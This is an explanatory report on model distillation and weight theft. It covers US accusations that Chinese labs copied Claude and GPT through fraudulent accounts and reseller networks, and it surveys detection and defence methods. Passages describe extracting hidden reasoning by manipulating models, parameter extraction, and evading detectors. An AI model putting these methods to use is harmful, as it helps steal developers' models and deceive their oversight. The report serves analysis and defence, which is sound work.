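Another reason is that weights are much larger than the answers used for distillation, which makes their theft easier to notice. The 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1 would take up about 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, even when compressed, are about 80 times as large. A service that sends its customers a million tokens a second sends 4.3 billion tokens in about 72 minutes, so a cap on outgoing data that allows normal business does little to stop distillation.

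RAND's third reason is that a developer can require people to use a model through software that makes the weights hard to copy. An API is such software, and distillation works through it. Even at RAND's highest security level, the isolated network has an exception for the service that customers use. A developer could therefore keep its weights from a foreign intelligence agency and still sell a rival all the answers it needed to train a student model.

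RAND's list drew on a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, and on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. RAND did not adopt the structure of existing frameworks such as ATLAS because it wanted to concentrate on theft of weights and spare readers outside the security industry the extra terminology. The resulting list is useful to a security team that wants to check every route to the weights, but less useful for judging how serious an act is, because it includes both API copying by a paying customer and armed burglary.

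The scores and security levels restore some of the distinction because they account for an attacker's resources, but they don't measure permission. A customer Anthropic has approved to train a competing model could send the same questions as one it has banned, and would learn just as much from the answers.

### Security commitments and distillation

Developers' safety frameworks have a similar gap. RAND describes these frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as committing a company to safety requirements that match a model's capabilities and risks. Security is one of those requirements, so it matters whether the company has promised to prevent copying through the API, theft by hacking, or both.

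Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for model weights, such as two-party approval, make it harder for an intruder or employee to copy the weights file, but they don't stop a paying customer from querying the model through its API.

Anthropic deals with copying by query through other means, including its training clause, identity checks and rules on ownership. For models it designates as "Covered Models", it may also keep and review prompts and answers for safety, even if it had agreed with a customer not to retain them. These measures could help it find someone who is distilling Claude, but they don't affect whether an intruder can copy the weights. A company's claim to meet a weight-security standard is therefore no reason to think its models are protected from distillation.

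Anthropic expects better defences against distillation through the API to make weight theft more attractive. A threat model that covered only the weights, or only the API, would leave out this effect.

### Where permission and reach disagree

In the clearest cases, judging an act by whether it was permitted gives the same result as judging it by how much of the model the person obtains. A foreign agency that breaks in and takes the weights acts without permission and gets the whole model, while a customer who asks for a recipe does neither. In less clear cases, an act can look serious by one standard and minor by the other.

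Suppose a student uses a stolen API key to write an essay. The student has broken into someone else's account and has no right to any of the model's answers. But the student learns almost nothing from the essay about how to reproduce the model, so a team that protects the model's weights has little reason to care, though the customer who is billed for the essay has more.

If an engineer who is allowed to work with the weights copies them to a laptop to finish a job at home, the security team has a very serious problem, even if the engineer means no harm and the breach of company rules might look minor. A complete copy is now on a machine that a criminal might find easy to hack.

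The only problem with the Singapore company using Claude for its accounts is that it lacks permission. Anthropic bars it because of who owns it, and it gets the same thing from Claude as any other customer. A company that distils DeepSeek's model, by contrast, has full permission but could end up with as good a copy as an unauthorised distiller would.

Parameter extraction is harder to classify. Someone who repeated the 2024 attack on OpenAI's ada without permission would be a paying customer in breach of contract. But they would obtain some of the model's actual weights, which would make them more like an intruder than a distiller, although they would have too few weights to be of much use to a competitor.

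Terms of service and threat models barely cover someone who buys logs of other people's conversations with a model. The buyer may have no agreement with the developer to break, and never touches its API or weights. But if the logs are genuine and cover the right subjects, the buyer can train the same student model as a customer who opened thousands of false accounts to collect them.

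## The copying campaigns reported against US developers

Since January 2025, US developers and officials have accused eight Chinese companies by name of distilling American models without permission. The accusations all concern how the companies used accounts and the models' answers, not theft of the models' weights. The accusers hold nearly all of the evidence.

### From R1 to the February statements

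When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, most American companies had yet to publicly match OpenAI's reasoning models, according to *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a US advocacy group. Some users noticed that R1 sounded like ChatGPT. OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on ChatGPT's answers, according to a timeline on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing its API restrictions to collect the reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from customers.

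OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to a House committee on February 12, 2026. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from US models automatically, and had reached OpenAI's service through outside routers that disguised where the requests came from. The legal and policy site Just Security quotes these passages. The same month, Google reported an attack that used 100,000 prompts to Gemini (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

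Anthropic published the first detailed figures on February 23. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and a reply, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said each of the three companies targeted Claude's reasoning, coding or use of tools. Moonshot also collected answers on computer vision and operating a computer. DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

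In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the 16 million as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". The count depends on Anthropic's view of what the customer meant to do with the answers.

### Alibaba and Kimi K3

In June 2026, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. The committee was about to hold a hearing on AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the US think tank SCSP, dates the exchanges to between April 22 and June 5. That is an average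 of about 640,000 a day.

Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Anthropic also told the senators distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Any such help would therefore have had to come from copying Anthropic's other models.

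In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had secretly distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to make Kimi K3, and called this "stealing proprietary US technology". Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it a "heist". Randy Xian of Moonshot replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15. Shen (2026) reported the exchange in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

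Xian's dates are good evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5. They don't rule out a small contribution, since fine-tuning on a modest set of answers can take hours or days. The window may also have been longer than two weeks. According to the Ukrainian article *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026), brief US export controls in June led Anthropic to switch off some of its models temporarily. If Fable 5 was one of them, some customers may have used it before July 1.

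Anthropic's later account gives Kratsios's claim little support. Its September report, which covers misuse it disrupted up to August 2026, mentions only one case involving Fable, a distillation case in which Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) appears to have tried to copy the model's computer security skills. Zhipu gave up because Fable's safeguards got in the way. In the same report, Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Claude Opus, an older line of models. US officials may have evidence from elsewhere, but Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, hasn't publicly confirmed that Moonshot trained K3 on it.

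### The advisory and the seven campaigns

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies listed the models each company had allegedly used. They said, for example, that StepFun had trained its Step 4 model on answers from nine versions of Claude and GPT, and that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. They also said MiniMax had used Claude's coding tool for ordinary programming work as well as for training data.

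The lists aren't all equally damning. Moonshot's includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that it could have run on its own machines.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse from espionage to dating scams and ends with distillation. It describes distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gives counts for five of the companies.

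| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 864,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so comparing them can mislead. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. In those two weeks DeepSeek sent about 80 times as many requests as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba's total can't simply be added to the 28.8 million in the June letter, because the two periods overlap by five weeks.

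Some of this use went beyond collecting answers to imitate. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems and reinforcement-learning tasks, and Zhipu used it to score and filter training data. The report includes the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, mainly because of how they obtained conversations.

### Whose accounts, whose conversations

Most of the accused companies reached Claude through proxy resellers, who used false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The agencies add that some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among their developers, and that others got access through cloud services or firms that offer many models in one place.

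The September report also accuses companies of sending Claude their own users' conversations. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly sent Claude some requests that users had meant for Kimi, then presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to collect Claude's reasoning for training.

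DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected customers who used its models through other companies' coding tools. One was working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defence ministry, and the forwarded requests contained valid passwords for a Russian government database. Another was building a case-management system for a Chinese police department.

Forwarding let Moonshot and DeepSeek serve customers with a stronger model than their own. It also gave them training data made of real requests, which are harder to get than answers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 23 million or the 12.1 million exchanges were forwarded, so it's unclear how many a company trained on.

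Xiaomi's case was different because its users did get answers from Xiaomi's own model. The company saved their sessions and later ran them through Claude to make training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract conversations for this, because most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but companies also commonly use free trials to launch products.

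SenseTime bought logged conversations from data vendors and trained on them, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible link to it. The reseller sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax created the reseller to harvest conversations. That is plausible, though a reseller can also make money by selling access to models that customers in China can't buy directly.

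### How the accusers identify a company

A developer can detect thousands of accounts asking similar questions much more easily than it can identify who is behind them. In February, Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company with "high confidence" by comparing internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and the infrastructure they came from. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own services.

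DeepSeek's accounts sent traffic in matching patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers at the company. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans, and was watching that traffic when MiniMax released the model it had been training.

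These methods are sensible, and a match with named employees is stronger evidence than an address in the right country. But outsiders can't check the matches, because Anthropic hasn't published the requests or the account records. Mistakes are also more likely when companies use the same resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts in the pool it linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it had to sort the traffic request by request. Anthropic gave less detail about how it did this in its September report than in its February one.

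OpenAI's memo describes the conduct of DeepSeek employees, which suggests that OpenAI too could connect the traffic to people. The agencies' section on attribution lists each company's alleged targets but not the records that would connect the company to them. Intelligence agencies often can't reveal their sources, but without those records, readers can test only the details of the accusations.

### Dates that don't fit

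The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. That detail is wrong, because most of the models on the list came out after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025.

| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Available before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
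| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

At most three of the twelve models could have helped train the original R1: GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the one the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini". DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 in March 2025 and of R1 in May, and could have used Claude 3.7 for those. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on September 29, too late for "mid-2025", and GPT-5 fits only if "mid-2025" includes August.

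The most charitable explanation is that the agencies merged several periods of collection under one date range. DeepSeek kept using the V3 name for new versions until the end of 2025, so it could have trained one of those on Sonnet 4.5's answers. The error makes the advisory a poor source on what R1, the model that started the dispute, was trained on. It doesn't show that DeepSeek was innocent, and GPT-4o was available in time for R1.

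The agencies also say that the widely quoted $5.6 million DeepSeek reported as V3's training cost is misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. Nobody can correct the figure without knowing how many answers DeepSeek had collected by December 2024, and none of the accusers has published a count for that period.

### How much text the campaigns produced

Anthropic doesn't say how long the exchanges were, so the counts are hard to interpret. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in the February statement would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. But that would be about seven times as much text as the roughly 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune the models it distilled from R1.

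Interconnects assumed longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. It compared this with the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open American model, and said that set could reasonably have been ten times as large. By that standard, the two companies had enough to improve their models noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely be enough for one serious experiment, and were probably the work of a small team that much of the company didn't know about.

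The September figures are much larger. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens each, or 1.5 trillion at 10,000 each, which is about a tenth of the tokens used to pretrain V3. Even so, at an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens of answers would cost only $3 million.

These totals probably overstate how much useful text the companies got. When a model works through a coding task, each request usually repeats the whole conversation so far. If a session has ten steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the ten exchanges contain 110,000 tokens in total but only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. Companies also use many exchanges to clean data they already have. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in one ten-day period, and most of them were used to clean up answers Zhipu had already collected.

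On the other hand, Anthropic can count only what it detects on its own service, so its count leaves out traffic to GPT and Gemini and may miss some of the traffic to Claude. Transcripts bought from a vendor also don't show up as requests from the buyer.

### What the accused companies and Beijing say

The accused companies have said very little. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper reported on the June letter. Xian's post about K3 is the most specific rebuttal from inside an accused company, but Xian posted it as an individual.

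Chinese officials have responded on behalf of the accused developers. The embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander". After the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

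That last point is probably true, but it doesn't show the double standard the ministry complains of. DeepSeek's terms allow customers to train other models on its answers, and many Chinese models are open-weight, so an American company can often distil them with permission. The ministry also responds as if the accusation were about distillation in general. The accusers say that distillation is legitimate, and they object to the false identities, the stolen cards and the breach of their terms. The ministry doesn't address those objections.

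A different part of the Chinese government seems to have taken some of the claims seriously. In September the country's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had leaked sensitive user data to Anthropic, according to unnamed people quoted in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) notes that Alibaba's much larger campaign isn't the focus, so the regulator appears to be worried about Chinese data going to an American company rather than about copying. The investigation doesn't prove that data was leaked, but it suggests officials don't think Anthropic made the forwarding up.

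The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. In February it argued that much of China's fast progress comes from distillation, and that people are therefore wrong to take this progress as evidence that the limits don't work. Anthropic thus has a reason to present distillation as large and important. This gives readers more reason to doubt claims about what the traffic achieved than to doubt that it existed.

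Some evidence also comes from sources other than a rival. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patent applications and found that several institutions linked to the military had trained systems on the answers of American models. The researchers described the practice themselves, but they don't work for the companies Anthropic named. The papers therefore show that Chinese institutions distil American models, but not who was behind the accounts.

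Some Chinese models give answers that identify them as Claude, which may also be a sign of copying. Nathan Lambert, posting as natolambert, attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's answers, including its reasoning. That's a reasonable explanation, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude conversations posted online. In either case, these answers don't show how much of Claude's output a company collected.

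### How much of Chinese progress this explains

The agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

The scale of a copying campaign is weak evidence of how much it improved the company's model. A large and elaborate campaign shows that the company expected the answers to be worth having. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could have been central to its recent models or a minor addition that saved its engineers some time.

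The White House was more restrained in its April memo on the campaigns, which said that copies made this way don't match the original. Kratsios, who wrote the memo, also argued that the abilities of companies that rely on distillation may not hold up as developers get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo fits poorly with the idea that distillation accounts for models that nearly match the best American ones. It doesn't strictly contradict the agencies, though, because a company could depend heavily on distillation and still end up with an inferior model.

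Anthropic has the most direct evidence on the other side. In its own experiments, distillation significantly improved student models' coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a student could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps across subjects. If so, counting the exchanges on a subject would understate what the student learns about it. But Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't describe the students, and a weak student has much more to gain than one of the leading Chinese models.

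SCSP's headline count of 44.8 million exchanges comes from Anthropic's February and June statements, so it was far out of date by October. SCSP describes the figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also compares American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap is narrowing, but SCSP warns that this doesn't show that distillation is the cause.

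The timing of the narrowing fits poorly with the agencies' view. By SCSP's approximate figures, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing happened before the earliest campaign they describe. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, although the agencies say several Chinese companies were distilling heavily that year. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have grown faster without distillation.

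The counts also don't correspond well to the quality of the models. Xiaomi has the smallest total in Anthropic's report, but in September its MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranked first among open models on one widely used index, according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026). According to the article, the improvement came from a much larger round of reinforcement learning, which cost $2.62 million. Xiaomi may have used Claude to prepare that training, since Anthropic says Xiaomi also generated data for reinforcement learning. Still, if the number of exchanges largely determined a model's quality, Alibaba should have been well ahead.

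People who train models for a living mostly think distillation helps, but only to a limited extent. Interconnects says the answers collected by Moonshot and MiniMax probably helped their later training, but doubts that they were crucial or that anyone could measure the benefit as months of progress. It sees distillation mainly as a way to get more computing power. A company that can't buy enough chips to generate its own training data can use a rival's data centre instead, and replacing a banned account is far easier than replacing a shipment of smuggled chips.

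Beren Millidge's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* instead compares the copying to the way American developers buy training data. They pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have doctors, lawyers and mathematicians solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers get much the same material from American models because it is cheaper and easier. Millidge expects that Chinese companies could build a similar industry if they lost access to those models, since China has plenty of experts too. The comparison is fair as far as training goes, but the experts, unlike Anthropic, agreed to sell their work.

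If Millidge is right, cutting off access would slow Chinese companies and raise their costs but wouldn't stop them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most. Larger companies have other data, such as ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices. By that reasoning, Moonshot and MiniMax have more to lose from better defences than Alibaba does, even though Alibaba sent Claude several times as many requests as all the others combined.

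## Detecting and blunting copying through an API

Someone copying a model through its API only has to ask questions, as any customer does, whereas an intruder who wants the model's weights has to do something no customer would, such as log in as an engineer. In February 2026, Anthropic published a prompt similar to ones it had seen in copying campaigns, with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest analysts might write the same thing, so the prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

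A developer therefore has to judge traffic patterns, and it will sometimes be wrong. It can try to find and stop copiers, or it can make its answers less useful for training. Either approach can harm honest customers.

### Signals in the traffic

Anthropic looks for a very large volume of requests, repetitive prompts, a focus on the few skills most valuable for training, and accounts that act together. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI adds signs that a developer can find in its billing records, including heavy use relative to the subscription, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and accounts that process as much text as a large company.

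Most of these signals can have an innocent explanation. A researcher testing a model on a maths benchmark sends thousands of similar questions, perhaps from a new account. A shop that uses a model to sort customer complaints sends the same instructions with every complaint. Links between accounts are stronger evidence, especially if the accounts use false names, but a university might pay for 50 accounts with one card.

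### Why most alarms can be false

Copiers are rare, so even a good detector can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, 500 of which belong to copiers, and its detector flags 95% of the copiers' accounts and 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 475 copiers' accounts and about 5,000 honest ones.

| | Copiers | Honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | About 5,000 |
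| Not flagged | 25 | About 994,500 |

475 / (475 + 4,998) ≈ 8.7%

Only about 9% of the flagged accounts belong to copiers. For at least half of them to belong to copiers, the detector could flag at most about one in 2,100 honest customers.

Many of the 5,000 honest customers would be researchers and heavy users whose work looks like copying, so the detector would probably flag them repeatedly. If the developer closed every flagged account, it would lose more than ten honest customers for each copier it removed. A copier who works through a reseller can move to another account the same day, but a researcher may have to abandon a half-finished study.

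A developer can make more of its flags correct by focusing on groups where copiers are more common. Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts, so it started there with a safeguard called "preserved thinking". The safeguard applies to all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models it applies only to those created on or after August 31, 2026. If 400 of the 500 copiers in the example were among 50,000 new accounts, the same detector would flag 380 copiers and 248 honest customers in that group, and 61% of its flags would be right. The drawback is that most of the honest customers who came under suspicion would be new ones.

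A second check on the flagged accounts would also help. If it confirmed 90% of the copiers and only 1% of the honest customers, about 430 copiers and 50 honest customers would remain flagged. This works only if the two checks are wrong about different accounts. Volume and repetition would both flag an honest benchmark researcher, so payment records are a better second check.

### A simple detector and a harder test

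Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, judged requests in batches of 1,500 instead of one at a time. Their software turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the batch with batches of past honest traffic:

MMD² = (average similarity within batch A) + (average similarity within batch B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

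Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two batches of requests by adding the average similarity within each batch and subtracting twice the average similarity between them. If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. A batch concentrated on one subject might have an average similarity of 0.8 within itself and 0.5 to the honest batch, which gives 0.6 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.4. The detector flags a batch when its result is higher than 95% of the results from comparing honest batches with each other, so the developer needs no examples of copying to set it up.

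The researchers tested this on 14 pairings of copiers' requests with normal ones, drawn from four copying methods. They also adapted six older detectors to the same task. The table shows the new detector and three of the older ones.

| Detector | Honest batches wrongly flagged | Caught when every request is a copier's | Caught when 10% are | Caught when 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 100% | 93.7% | 59.0% |
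| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 100% | 83.2% | 70.5% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 77.8% | 25.4% | 18.9% |

The new detector's main advantage is that it wrongly flagged only 0.3% of honest batches, while the six older ones wrongly flagged between 7.3% and 16.8%. It also doesn't change the answers, so it doesn't affect honest customers unless it flags them. But the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of batches. A customer who sends 150,000 requests fills 100 batches and has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent (1 − 0.997^100).

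The test was also fairly easy because many of the normal requests came from sources such as film reviews and news articles, while many of the copiers' requests came from Wikipedia text or medical questions. The detector responds to unfamiliar subjects, so an honest customer starting a new project could set it off too.

Two of the three researchers later helped test the detector on more copying methods, as part of an October 2026 benchmark of ten defences by Liu and colleagues. The benchmark used a teacher with 72 billion parameters, students with 7 billion, and 1,000 requests per copying attempt. The detector recognised a method that generates follow-up questions from templates. It could barely distinguish the simplest method from honest traffic. In that method, the copier takes prompts from existing collections and trains on the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues gathered most of their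 questions for *s1* in much the same way. Requests like Xiaomi's might be even harder to spot by subject, because they came from real users' sessions.

### Identity checks and shared warnings

If the content of requests reveals so little, developers have to rely more on knowing who sends them. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because people most often exploited these to set up fraudulent accounts. The stricter checks affect some of the same researchers whom traffic detectors are likely to flag by mistake.

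An identity check is still one of the fairest ways to respond to a flag. An honest customer can pass it and carry on, while a copier needs another convincing false identity. Copiers can buy these on the grey market, so the checks make copying slower and more expensive but don't stop it.

A copier who spreads requests over several companies may look ordinary to each of them. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The three agencies want companies to compare activity across developers, cloud platforms and services that offer many models. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other, however. And if companies act on each other's warnings without checking the evidence themselves, a laboratory that one of them wrongly flags could lose access to every leading model.

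### Keeping the reasoning hidden

Developers can also reduce what a copier gets from each request. They already withhold raw reasoning traces, and much of their recent work has gone into stopping them from leaking.

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had begun by the first week of July to extract protected reasoning from its models. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models until the models revealed the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. This was therefore copying by query, even though OpenAI had meant to keep the reasoning secret.

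*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes several protections OpenAI has since added. The API now discards hidden reasoning when a customer edits an earlier part of the conversation, and classifiers look for leaked reasoning in the instructions a model sends to outside tools. In an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried, but it is weaker evidence about attacks nobody has thought of yet.

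Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) similarly cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes the company as saying that distillers now take 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The 90% to 99% figure therefore seems to be about reasoning, and a copier could still collect ordinary answers. It also can't include copying that Anthropic fails to detect.

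Withholding a model's original reasoning protects it less if students can learn well without that reasoning, and the evidence on whether they can conflicts. OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that saw the exact reasoning did better than those that saw summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. But Javaheri and colleagues found that simple attacks using data easily available from current APIs improved students' reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did, once reinforcement learning followed. The results might differ because OpenAI's students had only a little reinforcement learning and worked on different subjects. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

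In *DistillGuard*, Jiang measured a large drop in maths scores after switching off the teacher's separate reasoning and removing the working from its answers. A customer who asked for help with a maths problem would have received only a final answer, such as "42". Commercial services usually leave the explanation in the answer, which inconveniences customers less but probably also gives less protection than Jiang's method.

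O'Shei objects that even the commercial version harms honest customers too much. They pay for the reasoning tokens, and people who run AI agents use the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, sometimes before it does damage. A summary helps somewhat, but it may leave out the step where the agent first went wrong.

### Answers that train badly

Jiang also tested defences that change the answer, against the simplest kind of copier, who asks each question once and trains on every reply without checking it. Of the nine settings, only removing the working gave much protection, and only in maths. In every other case the student model kept at least 93% of the score it would have had with no defence.

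Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't hinder copying. At the strongest setting, the student scored 69.4% in maths, slightly more than without the defence. When Jiang replaced 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, while its maths and coding scores hardly changed. If a developer did this to everyone, three in ten honest requests would also get a deliberately wrong answer. The defence would presumably work less well against a copier who keeps only correct answers, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1.

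How well more elaborate defences work depends on how the copier trains the student. One that Liu and colleagues tested steers the teacher towards tokens that hinder a student's learning. It weakened the copying method that uses follow-up questions but had little effect on two other copying methods. Another defence, which rewrites the teacher's reasoning, lowered students' performance more consistently, though only modestly.

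*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (LADS) tries to avoid the cost to honest users by changing only the randomness behind an answer. An answer x depends on the question q and on a random draw ε:

x = G(q, ε)

Normally, the service makes a new random draw for each request. With LADS, it computes the draw from a secret key, the subject of the question, and how many times that account has asked about the subject. Someone with one account gets answers as varied and as good as before. But if 50 accounts ask the same question, and it is each account's first on that subject, all 50 get the same answer.

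The paper's theory bounds the gap between a student model's error on its training data and its error on new data. If K accounts send T requests each, this bound normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of LADS, which has no prompts, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T because the extra accounts add nothing new. For a copier with 50 accounts, that makes the bound about seven times as large. With real prompts, the effect depends on how similar the accounts' prompts are.

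In the experiments, LADS lowered the maths and coding scores of three student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on answers from a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. It targets a copier who uses many accounts to collect answers about one skill, which fits what Anthropic reported in February. It should be less effective against someone who collects answers on many unrelated subjects. The promise to honest users also covers only individual accounts. A company that checked an answer by asking the same question from three accounts could get the same mistake three times and wrongly conclude that the answer was right.

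Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, propose a honeypot, which is bait that wastes an attacker's time. Their software scores each request on its length, its use of words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has been active. Once the score is high enough, the software adds a sentence to the answer that mentions an obscure topic, such as the old medical theory of the four humours. If the copier asks about that topic, the reply is true but almost useless for training, and it mentions more such topics.

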